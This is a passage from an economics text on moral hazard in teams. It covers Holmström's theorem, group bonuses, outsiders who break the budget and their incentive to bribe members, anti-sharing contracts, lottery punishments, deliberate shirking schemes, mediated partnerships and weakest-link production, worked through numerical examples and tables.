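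Iwata's and Nandeibam's results give weaker support for fixed percentages. They show only that percentages do as well as more complicated balanced rules, so a firm loses nothing by keeping its contract simple. That is no reason to prefer percentages unless complexity has drawbacks that the model omits.

The theory also doesn't easily explain how partnerships divide their profits. Bartling and von Siemens note that equal sharing appears to be widely used, which they find puzzling from the standpoint of incentives. Neither the 80/20 calculation nor Dai and Toikka's formula gives equal shares to members who differ as much as those in the example. Bartling and von Siemens suggest an explanation based on inequity aversion, a dislike of ending up with more or less than one's colleagues.

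Another difficulty is that Dai and Toikka assume the contract's designer knows less than the team's members, but law partners usually write their own agreement and know the work well. Dai and Toikka reply that a team may write its contract before it knows its circumstances, or even who its members will be. That is plausible for a firm that expects to admit new partners for decades, but less so for two doctors who open a practice together.

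Other theories explain profit sharing without assuming that contracts are designed for the worst case. In *Profit Sharing and Incentives*, Ozdenoren and Rubanov (2022) study a firm that can combine profit shares with bonuses based on imperfect measures of each person's work, and can sell the remaining shares to outside investors. They find that shares tend to go to productive people whose individual performance is hard to measure, which would explain partnerships in law and consulting. Their theory predicts less profit sharing where individual work becomes easier to measure. Dai and Toikka's model doesn't predict this decline, because team-based pay remains best in it even when the contract could use detailed measures of each member's performance.

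## Does an outsider who keeps forfeited pay solve the problem?

Holmström's remedy is to drop the balanced budget. The members agree that if output falls short of a target, they will give all of it to an outsider who supplies no effort.

### The group bonus

Under this contract, member i receives a bonus bᵢ if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. Each bonus must exceed the cost of that member's efficient effort, and the bonuses must total no more than the efficient output. In the two-member example, where the efficient output is 2, each member could receive 1 if output is at least 2.

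If member 2 chooses an effort of 1, member 1 must do the same to reach the target. Member 1 then gets a bonus of 1 at a cost of 1/2, for a payoff of 1/2. Any lower effort forfeits the whole bonus, so the best alternative is to do nothing, for a payoff of zero. Effort above 1 raises the cost but not the bonus. The same holds for member 2, so the efficient efforts are an equilibrium. The two bonuses then add up to the output of 2, and the outsider gets nothing.

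The theorem's proof fails here because the members' combined pay can now fall by more than the output lost. If one member's slacking reduced output to 1.9, the group bonus would cut the members' combined pay by 2. 鵜野 (2024) points out in the Japanese review *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisations") that the scheme works for a team of any size as long as luck plays no part in output.

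The contract also has bad equilibria. If member 2 does nothing, member 1 could reach the target only with an effort of 2, which costs 2 and earns a bonus of 1. Member 1 does nothing either, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. So is any pair of efforts that adds up to 2, provided neither exceeds about 1.41, the effort whose cost equals the bonus. With efforts of 1.4 and 0.6, the team reaches its target but bears a total effort cost of 1.16 instead of 1. The contract allows efficient effort but does not ensure it, which is one reason economists have tested group bonuses in the laboratory.

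### Selling the whole output to every member

An outsider can also restore incentives without a sudden drop in pay by using the earlier contract, which pays each member y − 1. In effect, each member pays a fee of 1 for the whole output. Kirstein and Cooter (2006), in *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams*, call such an arrangement "anti-sharing". Under this contract, an effort of 1 is each member's best choice whatever the colleague does, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which nobody works.

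The outsider collects 2 in fees, receives the output y, and pays out 2y, which leaves a profit of 2 − y. The contract gives both members a reason to work, but it also gives the outsider a reason to want output to fall, because the profit is zero at the efficient output and 0.5 if output drops to 1.5.

The members also need money to put at risk. In the additive team of n members, the outsider breaks even at the efficient output if each member pays a fee of n − 1. In a ten-person team, each member would pay 9 and end up with a payoff of 1/2, while the outsider would gain 9 from every unit of lost output. Holmström recognised that members with limited wealth might be unable to post such bonds. Rasmusen describes a partial solution in construction, where surety companies guarantee a contractor's performance for five to twenty times the contractor's net worth. He considers bonds impractical for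 poor workers, however.

The group bonus avoids this difficulty because it uses rewards instead of fines, so nobody's pay falls below zero. But rewards can be expensive when luck affects results. In Rasmusen's example with a single executive, hard work costs the executive 10 and raises the chance of a good year from 50% to 90%. A contract that pays 55 after a good year and takes 345 after a bad one would make the executive work hard and leave them just willing to accept the job. If the executive has no money to lose, the company can instead pay 25 after a good year and nothing after a bad one. The executive then expects a payoff of 12.5, although 5 would be enough to attract an applicant.

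### Why the members cannot punish themselves

A team without an outsider could promise to destroy any output below 2, but its members would have reason to break that promise. If output is 1.9, the effort is already spent, and both members would rather take 0.95 each than destroy the output. Both would therefore want to tear up the contract, and nobody would have a reason to stop them. If they foresee this, they will treat the contract as an equal split from the start, and each will choose an effort of 1/2.

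Rasmusen's textbook explains why an outsider helps by distinguishing punishments that waste something from those that don't. Renegotiation undermines the wasteful kind, because both sides can gain by cancelling it. In his example, a bank lends 11 for a car that is worth 12 to the borrower but only 7 to the bank. If the borrower slacks off and can't repay the loan, the bank does better to accept a settlement of 8 than to seize the car. The borrower therefore has no reason to work, and a bank that expects this won't lend.

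A punishment that only moves money from one person to another leaves no such gain to share. When the team produces 1.9, the outsider is entitled to all of it and would lose money by giving any back. Rasmusen calls such a manager a "public servant", an agent the workers appoint to enforce their own agreement. He also warns that this agent benefits when output falls short.

### An owner who need not watch anyone

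Holmström's outsider needs to know only the output, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's monitor had to earn the residual by watching the workers. The outsider also has to draw up the contract, stay out of production and refuse to renegotiate.

An owner who does none of the work can enforce group penalties that working partners could not credibly impose on themselves. Holmström therefore expected firms that partly separate ownership from labour to have an advantage over partnerships, even if they are no better at supervision.

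If a well-drafted contract can replace supervision, firms should have little use for supervisors, yet they spend heavily on them, and many owners take an active part in management. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, offered the explanation that the outsider may also act selfishly and earns more when the team fails.

### Bribing one member to shirk

Suppose the two members work under the group bonus of 1 each, and the outsider secretly offers member 2 a payment of 1.1 to reduce effort from 1 to 0.99. If member 2 accepts, output falls to 1.99, just below the target, and both members forfeit their bonuses.

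| | No bribe | Member 2 takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 1.99 |
| Outsider's income | 0 | 0.89 |
| Member 1's payoff | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Member 2's payoff | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The bribe wastes almost nothing and transfers member 1's bonus to the other two people. Because they both gain from the deal, the efficient efforts are no longer an equilibrium once such offers are possible.

Smaller bonuses don't remove the temptation. If each bonus were 0.6, the outsider would earn 0.8 when the team met its target, but could earn 1.29 by paying member 2 a bribe of 0.7. The outsider gains what the unbribed members forfeit, minus the small loss of output and the small amount by which the bribe exceeds the bonus. The members' bonuses can't be less than the cost of their effort, or they wouldn't work. In a team of ten with bonuses of 1, a bribe of 1.1 to one member would leave the outsider with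 nearly 9.

The deal depends on secrecy. If member 1 knew that member 2 would stop at 0.99, member 1 could work 1.01, reach the target and still have a payoff of 0.49. A member who only suspects that a colleague has taken a bribe doesn't know how much extra work is needed to reach the target.

Under the fee contract, even an open bribe would work once the members have paid their fees. The outsider could pay member 2 an extra 0.6 to do nothing. Member 1 would still choose an effort of 1, since that is the best choice whatever member 2 does. Output would fall to 1, leaving the outsider with 0.4 after the bribe, member 2 with 0.6 and member 1 with a loss of 0.5. The bribe would halve the surplus, and member 1 could avoid the loss only by refusing the contract beforehand.

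Adding a second outsider to discipline the first doesn't obviously help, because the second would have to benefit from something going wrong and could make secret deals too. In 鵜野's account of the argument, a contract that works for n members may fail for the n + 1 people involved once an outsider is added, and the same may be true of n + 2.

### Can the members keep the outsider honest?

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the outsider's temptation could be removed. He objected to Eswaran and Kotwal's assumptions that only the outsider sees the output and that the parties deal with each other only once. 鵜野 describes three safeguards Gaynor proposed.

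- **Dismissal.** Without luck, a shortfall proves that somebody shirked. If the members can see the output, they can treat any shortfall as evidence of a bribe and dismiss the outsider. The contract can also give the outsider nothing after a shortfall and send the forfeited money to charity.
- **Competition.** If many people could do the outsider's job at no cost to themselves, the members could replace an outsider who made more than the going rate with a cheaper rival.
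- **Fixed pay.** The outsider could receive the same fee whatever happened. In the example, the members might receive bonuses of 0.9 each and the outsider 0.2. The outsider would then have nothing to gain from a shortfall, even if nobody else could see the output.

Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller, political scientists who defended Eswaran and Kotwal in 1992, doubted that these safeguards would work in a real firm. (A different Miller studied partners' reports on each other.) They accepted that group punishment can be powerful. Hammond recalled that instructors in his air force basic training used it to make an unidentified culprit admit to damaging barracks equipment.

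According to 鵜野, they object that letting members dismiss the outsider defeats the outsider's purpose. Members with that power can demand their forfeited bonuses back in exchange for letting the outsider keep the job. If output is 1.9, they can again divide it among themselves, so the penalty no longer deters shirking. Hammond and Miller add that Holmström was trying to explain firms in which workers do not control their bosses, so giving workers that control does not address his question.

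Competition has its own weakness, because dismissal deters people only if they have something to lose. Rasmusen illustrates this with firms that pay above the market wage so that workers will fear losing their jobs. An outsider who expects to earn 0.1 a year honestly would need almost nine years to match the 0.89 from a single bribe, even without discounting the later years. But competition of the kind Gaynor describes drives that honest income to zero, so the outsider loses nothing by taking the bribe and leaving.

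A reputation for honesty may not last either. An outsider in the final year before retirement has no future job to protect and can take a bribe safely. If the members expect this, they will dismiss the outsider a year early. The previous year then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every year before it. This argument requires a known final date, so it fits a manager approaching a fixed retirement age better than an investment company with no planned end.

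Fixed pay removes the outsider's reason to offer a bribe, but somebody still has to receive the forfeited money, and Hammond and Miller argue that whoever does will have the same motive. A charity could bribe a worker as profitably as an owner could, and an outsider in charge of the donation might keep the money. This seems less worrying if the charity is large and knows nothing of the contract than if a relative of the outsider runs it. Their other objection is harder to avoid. A person on fixed pay has little reason to do the job well, and in a large firm the job includes working out what output is efficient and measuring whether the team has reached it.

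In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont introduced a group bonus for its fibres division, which had about 20,000 employees. They would get no bonus if profits were 80% of the target or less, and would be paid about 10% more than employees elsewhere in the company if profits reached 150%. A union representative asked how workers would know whether they had met the target. The question was reasonable because accounting rules leave managers some freedom to shift profit from one year to another. Hammond and Miller use the case to defend the assumption that an employer may see the team's output when the team cannot. Gaynor's assumption seems more natural for a small practice in which every partner can read the accounts.

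The Du Pont plan also shows that a graduated bonus may do little to motivate individual effort. If half of any extra profit went into a pool divided equally among employees, one who saved the division $10,000 would get 25 cents of it. Holmström's group bonus avoids this dilution only because everyone loses the whole bonus if there is even a tiny shortfall.

### When luck affects output

Luck weakens that threat. Rasmusen explains that when chance can push output above or below the target, a slight drop in effort no longer causes a sudden drop in a member's expected pay. Suppose luck changes the pair's output by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Near the efficient efforts, a small increase in effort raises the probability of reaching the target by half that increase. With a bonus of 1, extra effort therefore earns a member 1/2 per unit, so neither will work more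 than 1/2, whatever the target. At best, the team does as well as it did under the equal split. If the target stays at 2, the outcome is worse, because neither member works at all in the only equilibrium.

Doubling the bonuses to 2 restores the incentive. With a target of 2, both members choosing an effort of 1 is again an equilibrium. They reach the target half the time, so each expects pay of 1 and a payoff of 1/2. But after a success, the outsider now pays 4 in bonuses, while output is only between 2 and 3. After a failure, the outsider keeps output of between 1 and 2. The outsider breaks even on average, but must be rich enough to pay in large sums and willing to take them out.

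Luck also makes a bribe harder to detect. Under these larger bonuses, the outsider could bribe member 2 with 0.6 to do nothing. The team would then never reach its target, and the outsider would keep an average output of 1, for a profit of 0.4 after the bribe. Member 2 would gain 0.1. Member 1 would see only a missed target, which would have happened half the time even without the bribe. Gaynor's threat of dismissal depends on a shortfall being proof of misconduct, which it isn't when bad luck can also cause one.

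Uncertainty about the target has the same effect on effort as luck does. If members think the target is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, the calculation of their incentives doesn't change.

### A member in the outsider's role

A team that can't find a trustworthy outsider could give the role to one of its own members, as in the earlier example of a ten-member team with one idle member. Kirstein and Cooter analyse such contracts for identical members who each pay a fee to one colleague, the anti-sharer, and each receive an amount equal to the team's full output in return. The anti-sharer never gains from extra output, so they do no work, while the others choose the efforts that are best given that one person isn't working.

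In the additive example, each of the n − 1 workers contributes 1/2 to the surplus.

| Members | Surplus with one anti-sharer | Surplus with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.95 |

A pair does better to share equally, but teams of three or more do better with anti-sharing. If a team of three sets the fee at about 1.17, the anti-sharer and the two workers each get a payoff of 1/3, compared with 0.28 under equal shares, so nobody has to be forced into either role.

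The comparison depends heavily on how the members' efforts combine. In the additive team, the others are just as productive when the anti-sharer stops working. But if a surgical team's only anaesthetist took the role, the surgeons couldn't operate and output would be zero. Kirstein and Cooter find that anti-sharing becomes less attractive as members' efforts raise one another's productivity more. When members differ, Kirstein and Cooter recommend giving the role to the least productive, taking into account what that person adds to the others' work.

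*Anti-Sharing as a Theory of Partnerships and Firms* suggests that an anti-sharer inside the team may explain why partnerships have senior or managing partners, and that an outside anti-sharer offers a theory of the incorporated firm. The first suggestion fits managing partners who give up client work, but it fits less well with how they are likely to be paid. In a team of three or more, the anti-sharer's income falls whenever output rises, which would be a strange way to reward the person in charge. It would also give that person the same reason an outsider has to bribe a colleague.

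### A fixed budget for pay

The outsider has a conflict of interest because total pay can change by more than output does. An employer who commits to a fixed wage bill has no such conflict, since every extra unit of output adds to profit. Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, study employers who set the total in advance and can decide only how to divide it among the workers. Universities and government departments often have to work within budgets like this. A fixed total is also useful when only the employer can judge performance, because an employer who has to spend the money anyway can't save any by pretending people worked badly.

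They find that the employer does as well with such a budget as if pay could vary freely with verifiable results, if at least two workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay and not about how much it varies. Two of these workers each receive a piece rate, which rises with their own results, plus half of whatever remains in the budget after all the piece rates, even if that remainder is negative. Everyone else can keep the contract that would have been best without the fixed budget, because the two risk-neutral workers absorb all the variation.

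For the pair in the example, suppose an employer can observe each member's effort and sets a total wage bill of 2. Member i earns 2aᵢ in piece-rate pay, plus half of 2 − 2a₁ − 2a₂. Member 1 therefore receives 1 + a₁ − a₂ and member 2 receives 1 + a₂ − a₁, which always add up to 2. Each extra unit of effort raises a member's own pay by one unit, so both choose an effort of 1. The employer keeps y − 2, and paying someone to shirk would reduce that amount.

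If all the workers dislike risk, a fixed budget can be costly in a small team. The cost per worker shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows, because each worker bears a smaller share of the variation in the remainder. Ishiguro and Yasuda also find that the best contract in these cases is generally not a contest with fixed prizes for first and second place, even though a contest would also keep total pay constant.

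The result requires a separate measure of each worker's performance, so it does not help a team that can measure only its joint output. If pay depended on y alone and its total were fixed, one member's pay could rise with output only if another's fell. In a pair, at most one person would then have a reason to work.

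## Can a team discipline itself with threats that stay inside it?

Under a balanced budget, the members' combined pay can fall by no more than the output they lose, which is too little to deter everyone. Two proposals work around this limit while keeping all the money in the team. Rasmusen proposes threatening risk-averse members with a lottery. Legros, in his thesis, and later Legros and Matthews propose having one member occasionally shirk on purpose, so that the team can sometimes tell from its output whether a colleague is working.

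### A lottery that nobody wants to start

Suppose the additive team has three members. When each exerts the efficient effort of 1, output is 3 and each member receives 1, which leaves a payoff of 1/2 after effort costs. If output falls below 3, a random draw decides who gets what. Rasmusen compares two kinds of draw. In the "scapegoat" contract, one member loses everything the contract can take, and the others divide that money and the output. In the "massacre" contract, all but one member lose that much, and the remaining member receives all the money taken and the output.

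To see the difference, suppose the members have no savings, so the least they can receive is zero. Suppose also that they are risk-averse, so they would accept 0.64 for certain in place of an even chance of 0 or 3, and that their wealth doesn't affect how they view a gamble. The table shows what each member faces if output is just short of 3.

| Rule after a shortfall | What a member may receive | Average | Certain sum a member would accept instead |
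|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Scapegoat | 0 (chance 1/3) or 1.5 (chance 2/3) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Massacre | 0 (chance 2/3) or 3 (chance 1/3) | 1 | 0.38 |

All three rules pay out the same total, but the draws make the members worse off.

Shirking also saves effort, and once output has missed the target, a shirker has no reason to cut effort only slightly. Under the scapegoat contract, a shirker does best by choosing an effort of about 0.2, which yields a gamble worth 0.57 net of effort. That beats the 0.5 from working honestly, so the contract fails. Under the massacre contract, shirking is worth at most 0.34, so everyone works. Members who cared only about their average payoff would ignore both threats, because they would treat the draw as an equal split. They would choose an effort of 1/3 and expect a payoff of 0.72.

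The scapegoat contract can work if members have savings it can take. For these members, it works once it can take about 0.16 from the loser on top of all his or her pay. If they were less risk-averse, and valued the even chance of 0 or 3 at 0.98, it would have to take about 0.53, while the massacre contract would still need no savings. Even mildly risk-averse people will work if they are rich enough, because each further dollar they could lose would hurt them more than the last.

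Rasmusen proves that, if the members are identical, the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does. Under a balanced budget, every draw that treats the members alike gives each of them the same average payment, an equal share of the output. The massacre puts as much probability as possible on the worst payment and the rest on the largest payment the team could make. Any other draw can be turned into a massacre by moving probability from the payments in between to these two extremes while keeping the average the same, and a risk-averse person dislikes every such change.

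Rasmusen, like Holmström, assumes that luck plays no part in output, so a team that works efficiently never holds the draw. Its members receive fixed pay and bear no risk, so the threat costs nothing if it succeeds. Risk aversion usually makes incentives expensive, because a worker whose pay varies with luck wants compensation for the variation, but here it only makes the threat a stronger deterrent.

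### Making sure that the draw takes place

Once output has fallen short, the members have the same reason to cancel the draw as they had to cancel the destruction of output. All of them would prefer an equal split to a gamble with the same average. If they expect to agree on an equal split, the threat of a draw won't deter them from shirking.

Rasmusen answers that after the draw, the winner gains from the contract and will refuse to change it, so the members only have to prevent a new agreement after the shortfall and before the draw. They could do this by making the draw automatic and immediate. He mentions that electrical manufacturers in a price-fixing conspiracy considered, but never adopted, a plan to allot orders at random according to stock market results in the *Wall Street Journal*. If output takes time to appear, the members can instead hold the draw after they have chosen their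 efforts but before they know the output. A team in which no one shirked loses nothing by this, so anyone who objects must have shirked.

Under the lottery, nobody always gains from the team's failure, as an outsider would, but bad luck would seriously weaken the scheme. Suppose an accident pushes output just below 3 although everyone worked. Under the massacre contract, each member has spent effort worth 0.5 and holds a gamble worth 0.38. Rasmusen calls the absence of luck a major weakness of his model, since accidental punishments would be harsher under a massacre contract than under a scapegoat contract and might cancel the massacre contract's advantage. The contracts can also have inefficient equilibria, because a member who expects a colleague to shirk may see no point in working hard if the lottery will be held anyway.

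### One member shirks on purpose

Schemes that use deliberate shirking don't require members to be risk-averse. In his thesis, Legros solves the two-member example in which output is y = a₁ + a₂, each member's effort cost is a²/2, and efforts range from 0 to 2. In his solution, both members occasionally choose an inefficient effort. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* present a simpler scheme from Legros and Matthews in which only one member does so.

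Member 1 chooses an effort of 0 with a small probability ε and an effort of 1 otherwise. Member 2 always chooses 1 and doesn't know in advance what member 1 will do. The sharing rule includes a fine k:

| Output | Member 1 receives | Member 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | (y − 1)²/2 | y − (y − 1)²/2 |
| Less than 1 | y + k | −k |

The payments add up to y at every output.

If member 2 chooses 1, then y − 1 equals member 1's effort, a₁. Member 1 receives a₁²/2, which is also the cost of that effort, so the payoff is zero whatever member 1 does. Member 1 is therefore willing to work most of the time and occasionally do nothing.

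When member 2 works as agreed, output is 2 with probability 1 − ε and 1 otherwise. Member 2 receives 3/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected payoff after an effort cost of 1/2 is 1 − ε/2. A little more effort would lower this payoff, since it would raise expected pay at a rate of only ε and effort cost at a rate of 1.

**Member 2, shirking.** With an effort a below 1, member 2 escapes the fine if member 1 works and pays it if member 1 is idle. The expected payoff is

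(1 − ε)(1 + a − a²/2) − εk − a²/2.

This is largest at a = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), slightly less than 1/2. Putting that effort into the formula and comparing the result with 1 − ε/2 shows that shirking does not pay if

k ≥ (1 − ε)²/(2ε(2 − ε)) − 1/2.

For small ε, the right side is close to (1 − ε)/(4ε) − 1/2. If member 1 is idle one time in a hundred, a fine of about 24 is enough.

The surplus is 1 when member 1 works and 1/2 when member 1 is idle, so on average it is 1 − ε/2, or 0.995 in this case. The rule as written gives all of it to member 2. A fixed payment of about 0.5 from member 2 to member 1, whatever the output, splits the average surplus equally without changing anyone's incentives. Each then receives about 1 when output is 2 and about 0.5 when output is 1. No other output occurs, so nobody ever pays the fine.

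### Why the team can come close but not get there

When both members are supposed to be working, either could be responsible for an output of 1.5. But when member 1 is idle, output equals member 2's effort, so an output below 1 means that member 2 has shirked. Member 1 cannot push output below 1 while member 2 supplies a full unit, so the fine can go to member 1 without giving member 1 a way to earn it by shirking.

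If member 1 never shirked, this evidence would disappear. Member 2 could cut effort to 1/2, output would be 1.5, and no fine would be due, however large the fine was set. Member 2's payoff would rise from 1 to 5/4. To cancel this gain, the expected fine, ε × k, has to be about 1/4. As ε shrinks, the members can keep the expected fine at that level by raising k in inverse proportion to ε, but when ε is zero, no finite fine can cancel the gain.

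Legros describes this as a discontinuity. Full efficiency rules out random behaviour, because any chance of an inefficient effort lowers the average surplus. His main theorem shows that a partnership can get arbitrarily close to the efficient surplus under mild conditions, chiefly that output and costs change without jumps.

No contract of this kind is best, because a smaller ε with a larger fine always gives a little more surplus. Legros worries that partners might therefore negotiate forever, with each proposal using a smaller ε than the last. He finds that they will settle if delay makes them worse off and will otherwise never agree. In practice, they would presumably stop when the fine exceeded what member 2 could pay.

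### How much the last few per cent cost

The size of the fine depends heavily on how close to efficiency the team wants to be.

| How often member 1 is idle | Average surplus | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | 0.854 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 249 |

With no fine, member 2 receives nothing when output is below 1, and the team still reaches 85% of the best surplus, compared with 75% under the equal split. The earlier 75% ceiling for a pair applied only when members did not randomize their efforts. Member 1's payoff here is zero, and member 2 may have no savings to make a fixed payment, but the members could toss a coin for the roles beforehand. Each would then expect 0.427, compared with 0.375 from equal shares.

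Reaching 95% of the best surplus requires members to put more money at risk. If they also use a fixed payment to divide the gains equally, member 2 must be able to pay about 2.1 after a shortfall, roughly twice his or her normal pay. At 99.5%, the sum is about 25 times normal pay. A law partner might be able to risk two years' income, but hardly anyone could risk 25 years' income.

In *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, the 1992 discussion paper that preceded their 1993 article, Legros and Matthews point out that the payments partners make in equilibrium need not be arbitrarily large, as the example shows. Miller, by contrast, stresses that the punishments that enforce the equilibrium grow without limit as the outcome approaches efficiency.

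Legros's thesis contains a case in which the large payments must sometimes be made. Each of two partners either works, at a cost of 1, or shirks. Output is 0 if both shirk, 1 if one works, and between 2 and 3 if both work. To come close to efficiency, both partners must shirk at random. As they shirk less often, the payment one owes the other after an output of 0 or 1 becomes enormous, and both outputs sometimes occur even when the partners follow the plan.

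Legros suggests that such partners could sign a contract they cannot honour. If an output of 0 would ruin one partner, that partner will always work if the colleague might be shirking. The contract can then make the colleague indifferent between working and shirking, and the colleague shirks only rarely. But Legros concedes that people who thought they might slip by accident would never sign. The same applies to member 2 in the additive example, who pays 24 for falling slightly short when member 1 happens to be idle. A little bad luck on such a day would also trigger the fine, because it begins just below the output that honest work produces.

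### Trusting a partner to shirk at the right rate

Member 1 is indifferent among all efforts, so the contract gives member 1 no reason to be idle exactly 1% of the time. If member 2 came to believe that member 1 always worked, member 2's best effort would drop to about 1/2. Member 2 can tell from output afterwards whether member 1 was idle, but needs many rounds to check the 1% rate, because a partner who follows the agreement has a 37% chance of working a hundred times in a row.

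The fine partly protects against this kind of drift. If member 2 cuts effort to 1/2, member 1 can do nothing, bring output down to 1/2 and collect 24. Member 2 should expect this, and so has reason to keep working even if member 1's promise to be idle sometimes is not very credible by itself. Member 2 is therefore unlikely to assume that member 1 never shirks, though this doesn't hold the rate at exactly 1%.

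Legros offers two ways to understand the random choice. Member 1 might not randomise, as long as member 2 believes there is a small chance that member 1 will be idle. Legros does not explain where this belief would come from, beyond suggesting past experience, knowledge of the partner in other circumstances, or talks before they sign. Alternatively, the partners could build a machine that privately tells each of them what to do.

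In *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, Obara and Rahman (2006) develop the second idea for teams whose output is partly random. A mediator usually tells everyone to work, but occasionally tells one member in secret to shirk. The mediator's instructions are recorded, so the contract can refer to them. If the results are good when a member was told to shirk, that member pays all the others. Obara and Rahman call this person a "secret principal" because he or she briefly takes the role that Holmström's outsider holds permanently.

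In the additive pair, the mediator could tell member 1 to be idle one time in a hundred. The contract would work as follows:

- If the instruction was to work, member 2 receives 1 and member 1 receives y − 1.
- If the instruction was to be idle, member 2 receives 0.5 + 100(y − 1) and member 1 receives the rest.

Member 2 doesn't know which rule applies. An extra unit of effort has a 1% chance of earning member 2 100, which is worth 1 on average, so member 2 chooses an effort of 1. When told to work, member 1 keeps every extra unit of output and also chooses 1. When told to be idle, member 1 would lose 99 for each extra unit of output and so does nothing. The surplus is again 0.995 and the budget balances, but now both members strictly prefer their intended effort levels. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (2025) finds a similar advantage in a model of a worker whose clients may accept or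 reject him. A worker who randomises unaided must be indifferent between effort and shirking, and secret instructions remove that requirement.

The stakes are higher than before, however, because member 2 would owe 99.5 for doing nothing on a day when member 1 was idle. The scheme also depends on a mediator who keeps secrets. Unlike Holmström's outsider, the mediator receives none of the output and gains nothing directly when the team fails. But a dishonest mediator could sell member 2 advance notice of the days when member 1 has orders to work. Member 2's pay is fixed on those days, so the notice would save an effort cost of 1/2.

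*Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) gives the general condition for such schemes. For every profitable way of shirking, there must be some pattern of behaviour in the group under which the results would statistically clear at least one member. That member can then safely receive the money the others forfeit. In the pair, member 1's idleness creates such a pattern.

### Collusion

Two members have little to gain from colluding against a contract that keeps all the money between them. A secret deal can only move money between them or change the surplus, which is already within half a per cent of its maximum when ε is 0.01. Member 1 also cannot credibly promise member 2 a day without the risk of a fine. Under the scheme with the fine, member 1 could announce "I am working today", stay idle, and collect 24 if member 2 believed the announcement and slacked off.

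A third member changes this. Miller explains that the general Legros–Matthews scheme compensates one member exactly for effort at any output that member could have caused alone. At other outputs, that member collects fines from everyone else. Suppose three members produce 3 when all of them work and 2 when only member 1 is idle, and that members 2 and 3 each pay member 1 a fine if output is below 2. Member 1 could stay idle, bribe member 3 to slack off slightly, reimburse member 3's fine and lost pay, and keep member 2's fine. A larger fine makes this deal more profitable.

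Eswaran and Kotwal's objection to the outsider therefore applies to the member who collects the fines. Secret instructions don't remove it, since a secret principal also gains when the others produce less. Obara and Rahman acknowledge that their contracts are vulnerable to collusion but don't analyze the problem formally.

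## Which production technologies make the problem disappear?

Lotteries, deliberate shirking and secret instructions help teams whose output does not show who worked too little. Some teams need none of these devices because of how their members' efforts combine. Legros found a test that identifies such teams, and Legros and Matthews later published a necessary and sufficient condition for full efficiency.

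### A test for full efficiency

Start from the efficient efforts and choose some other output, y. For each member, find the cheapest effort that would bring output to y if everybody else stayed at the efficient effort. Call it aᵢ. If at least one member has no such effort, y causes no difficulty. If every member has one, subtract the costs of all these efforts from y. Some balanced sharing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium if and only if the result never exceeds the efficient surplus:

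y − c₁(a₁) − … − cₙ(aₙ) ≤ y\* − c₁(a₁\*) − … − cₙ(aₙ\*).

The reason is that each member who could cause y must not gain by doing so. This puts a ceiling on that member's pay at y:

sᵢ(y\*) − cᵢ(aᵢ\*) + cᵢ(aᵢ).

A balanced budget pays out exactly y, so if everyone has a ceiling, the ceilings must add up to at least y. This is the inequality above. If it holds, the team can divide y without exceeding anyone's ceiling. A member who could not have caused y has no ceiling and can safely receive whatever the others must forfeit.

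In the additive pair, the efficient output is 2 and the surplus is 1. Either member could reduce output to 1.9 by choosing an effort of 0.9, which costs 0.405. Subtracting this cost twice from 1.9 leaves 1.09, which is more than 1, so the test fails. If the members split the efficient output equally, a member who receives more than 0.905 when output is 1.9 would gain by reducing effort. To prevent this, the two together can receive at most 1.81, so the remaining 0.09 cannot go to anyone in the team.

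The figure of 1.09 combines the output after one member's cut with the cost savings from both members' cuts, because the contract has to deter each member separately. The pair could never earn a surplus of 1.09, since output would be only 1.8 if both chose 0.9.

In Legros's terms, a member who could not have caused a given output cannot "mimic" the others. Holmström's outsider is the extreme case, because an outsider supplies no effort and so cannot cause any shortfall. Legros suggests that partners who need a manager could take turns in the job, so that the managing partner could also receive the others' fines.

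A working member can sometimes do this too. Suppose member 1 of the additive pair works fixed hours, and so can choose only 0 or 1, while member 2 can choose any effort. If output is 1.9, member 2 must have fallen short, and member 1 can take all of the output. Only an output of 1 could result from either member shirking. At that output, the test gives 1 − 0 = 1, which just passes, and each member can receive 1/2. The efficient efforts are then an equilibrium, even though member 2 can still choose any effort.

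### Production that fails at its weakest link

Under weakest-link production, the smallest effort determines output:

y = min(a₁, a₂).

This is the simplest Leontief technology, and an aeroplane's departure is close to it. Adams (2002), in *Does Size Really Matter?*, quotes an account in which a flight cannot leave until staff have finished all the ramp and gate tasks, so one late crew can delay the flight even if the others finish on time.

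Any effort a member makes above the colleague's is wasted, so efficient efforts must be equal. If effort costs each member a²/2, a common effort of a yields a surplus of a − a², which is largest at a = 1/2. Output is then 1/2 and the surplus is 1/4.

Either member could reduce output to 0.4 by choosing an effort of 0.4. Subtracting two effort costs of 0.08 from this output leaves 0.24, which is below the best surplus of 0.25. The test also passes at every other output below 1/2, because the amount left is the surplus the team would earn if both members chose the effort that produces that output, and it cannot exceed the best surplus. Higher outputs cause no difficulty because neither member can raise output above 1/2 alone.

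Equal shares are enough to sustain the efficient efforts. If member 2 chooses 1/2, each unit of effort from member 1 raises output by one unit until member 1's effort also reaches 1/2. Member 1 receives half of that extra output, which covers the marginal cost of effort up to 1/2, and effort beyond that adds no output. The members work as hard as the additive pair does under equal shares, but that level is efficient here because each extra unit of output requires a unit of effort from both members, and the combined cost would exceed the gain.

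Holmström's theorem does not apply because output has a kink at the efficient efforts. Output falls one for one if a member works slightly less but does not change if they work slightly more, so no single marginal product exists to set equal to marginal cost. The adding-up condition still limits how hard a balanced rule can make people work, but at this kink that limit equals the efficient efforts.

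#### Shares when members' costs differ

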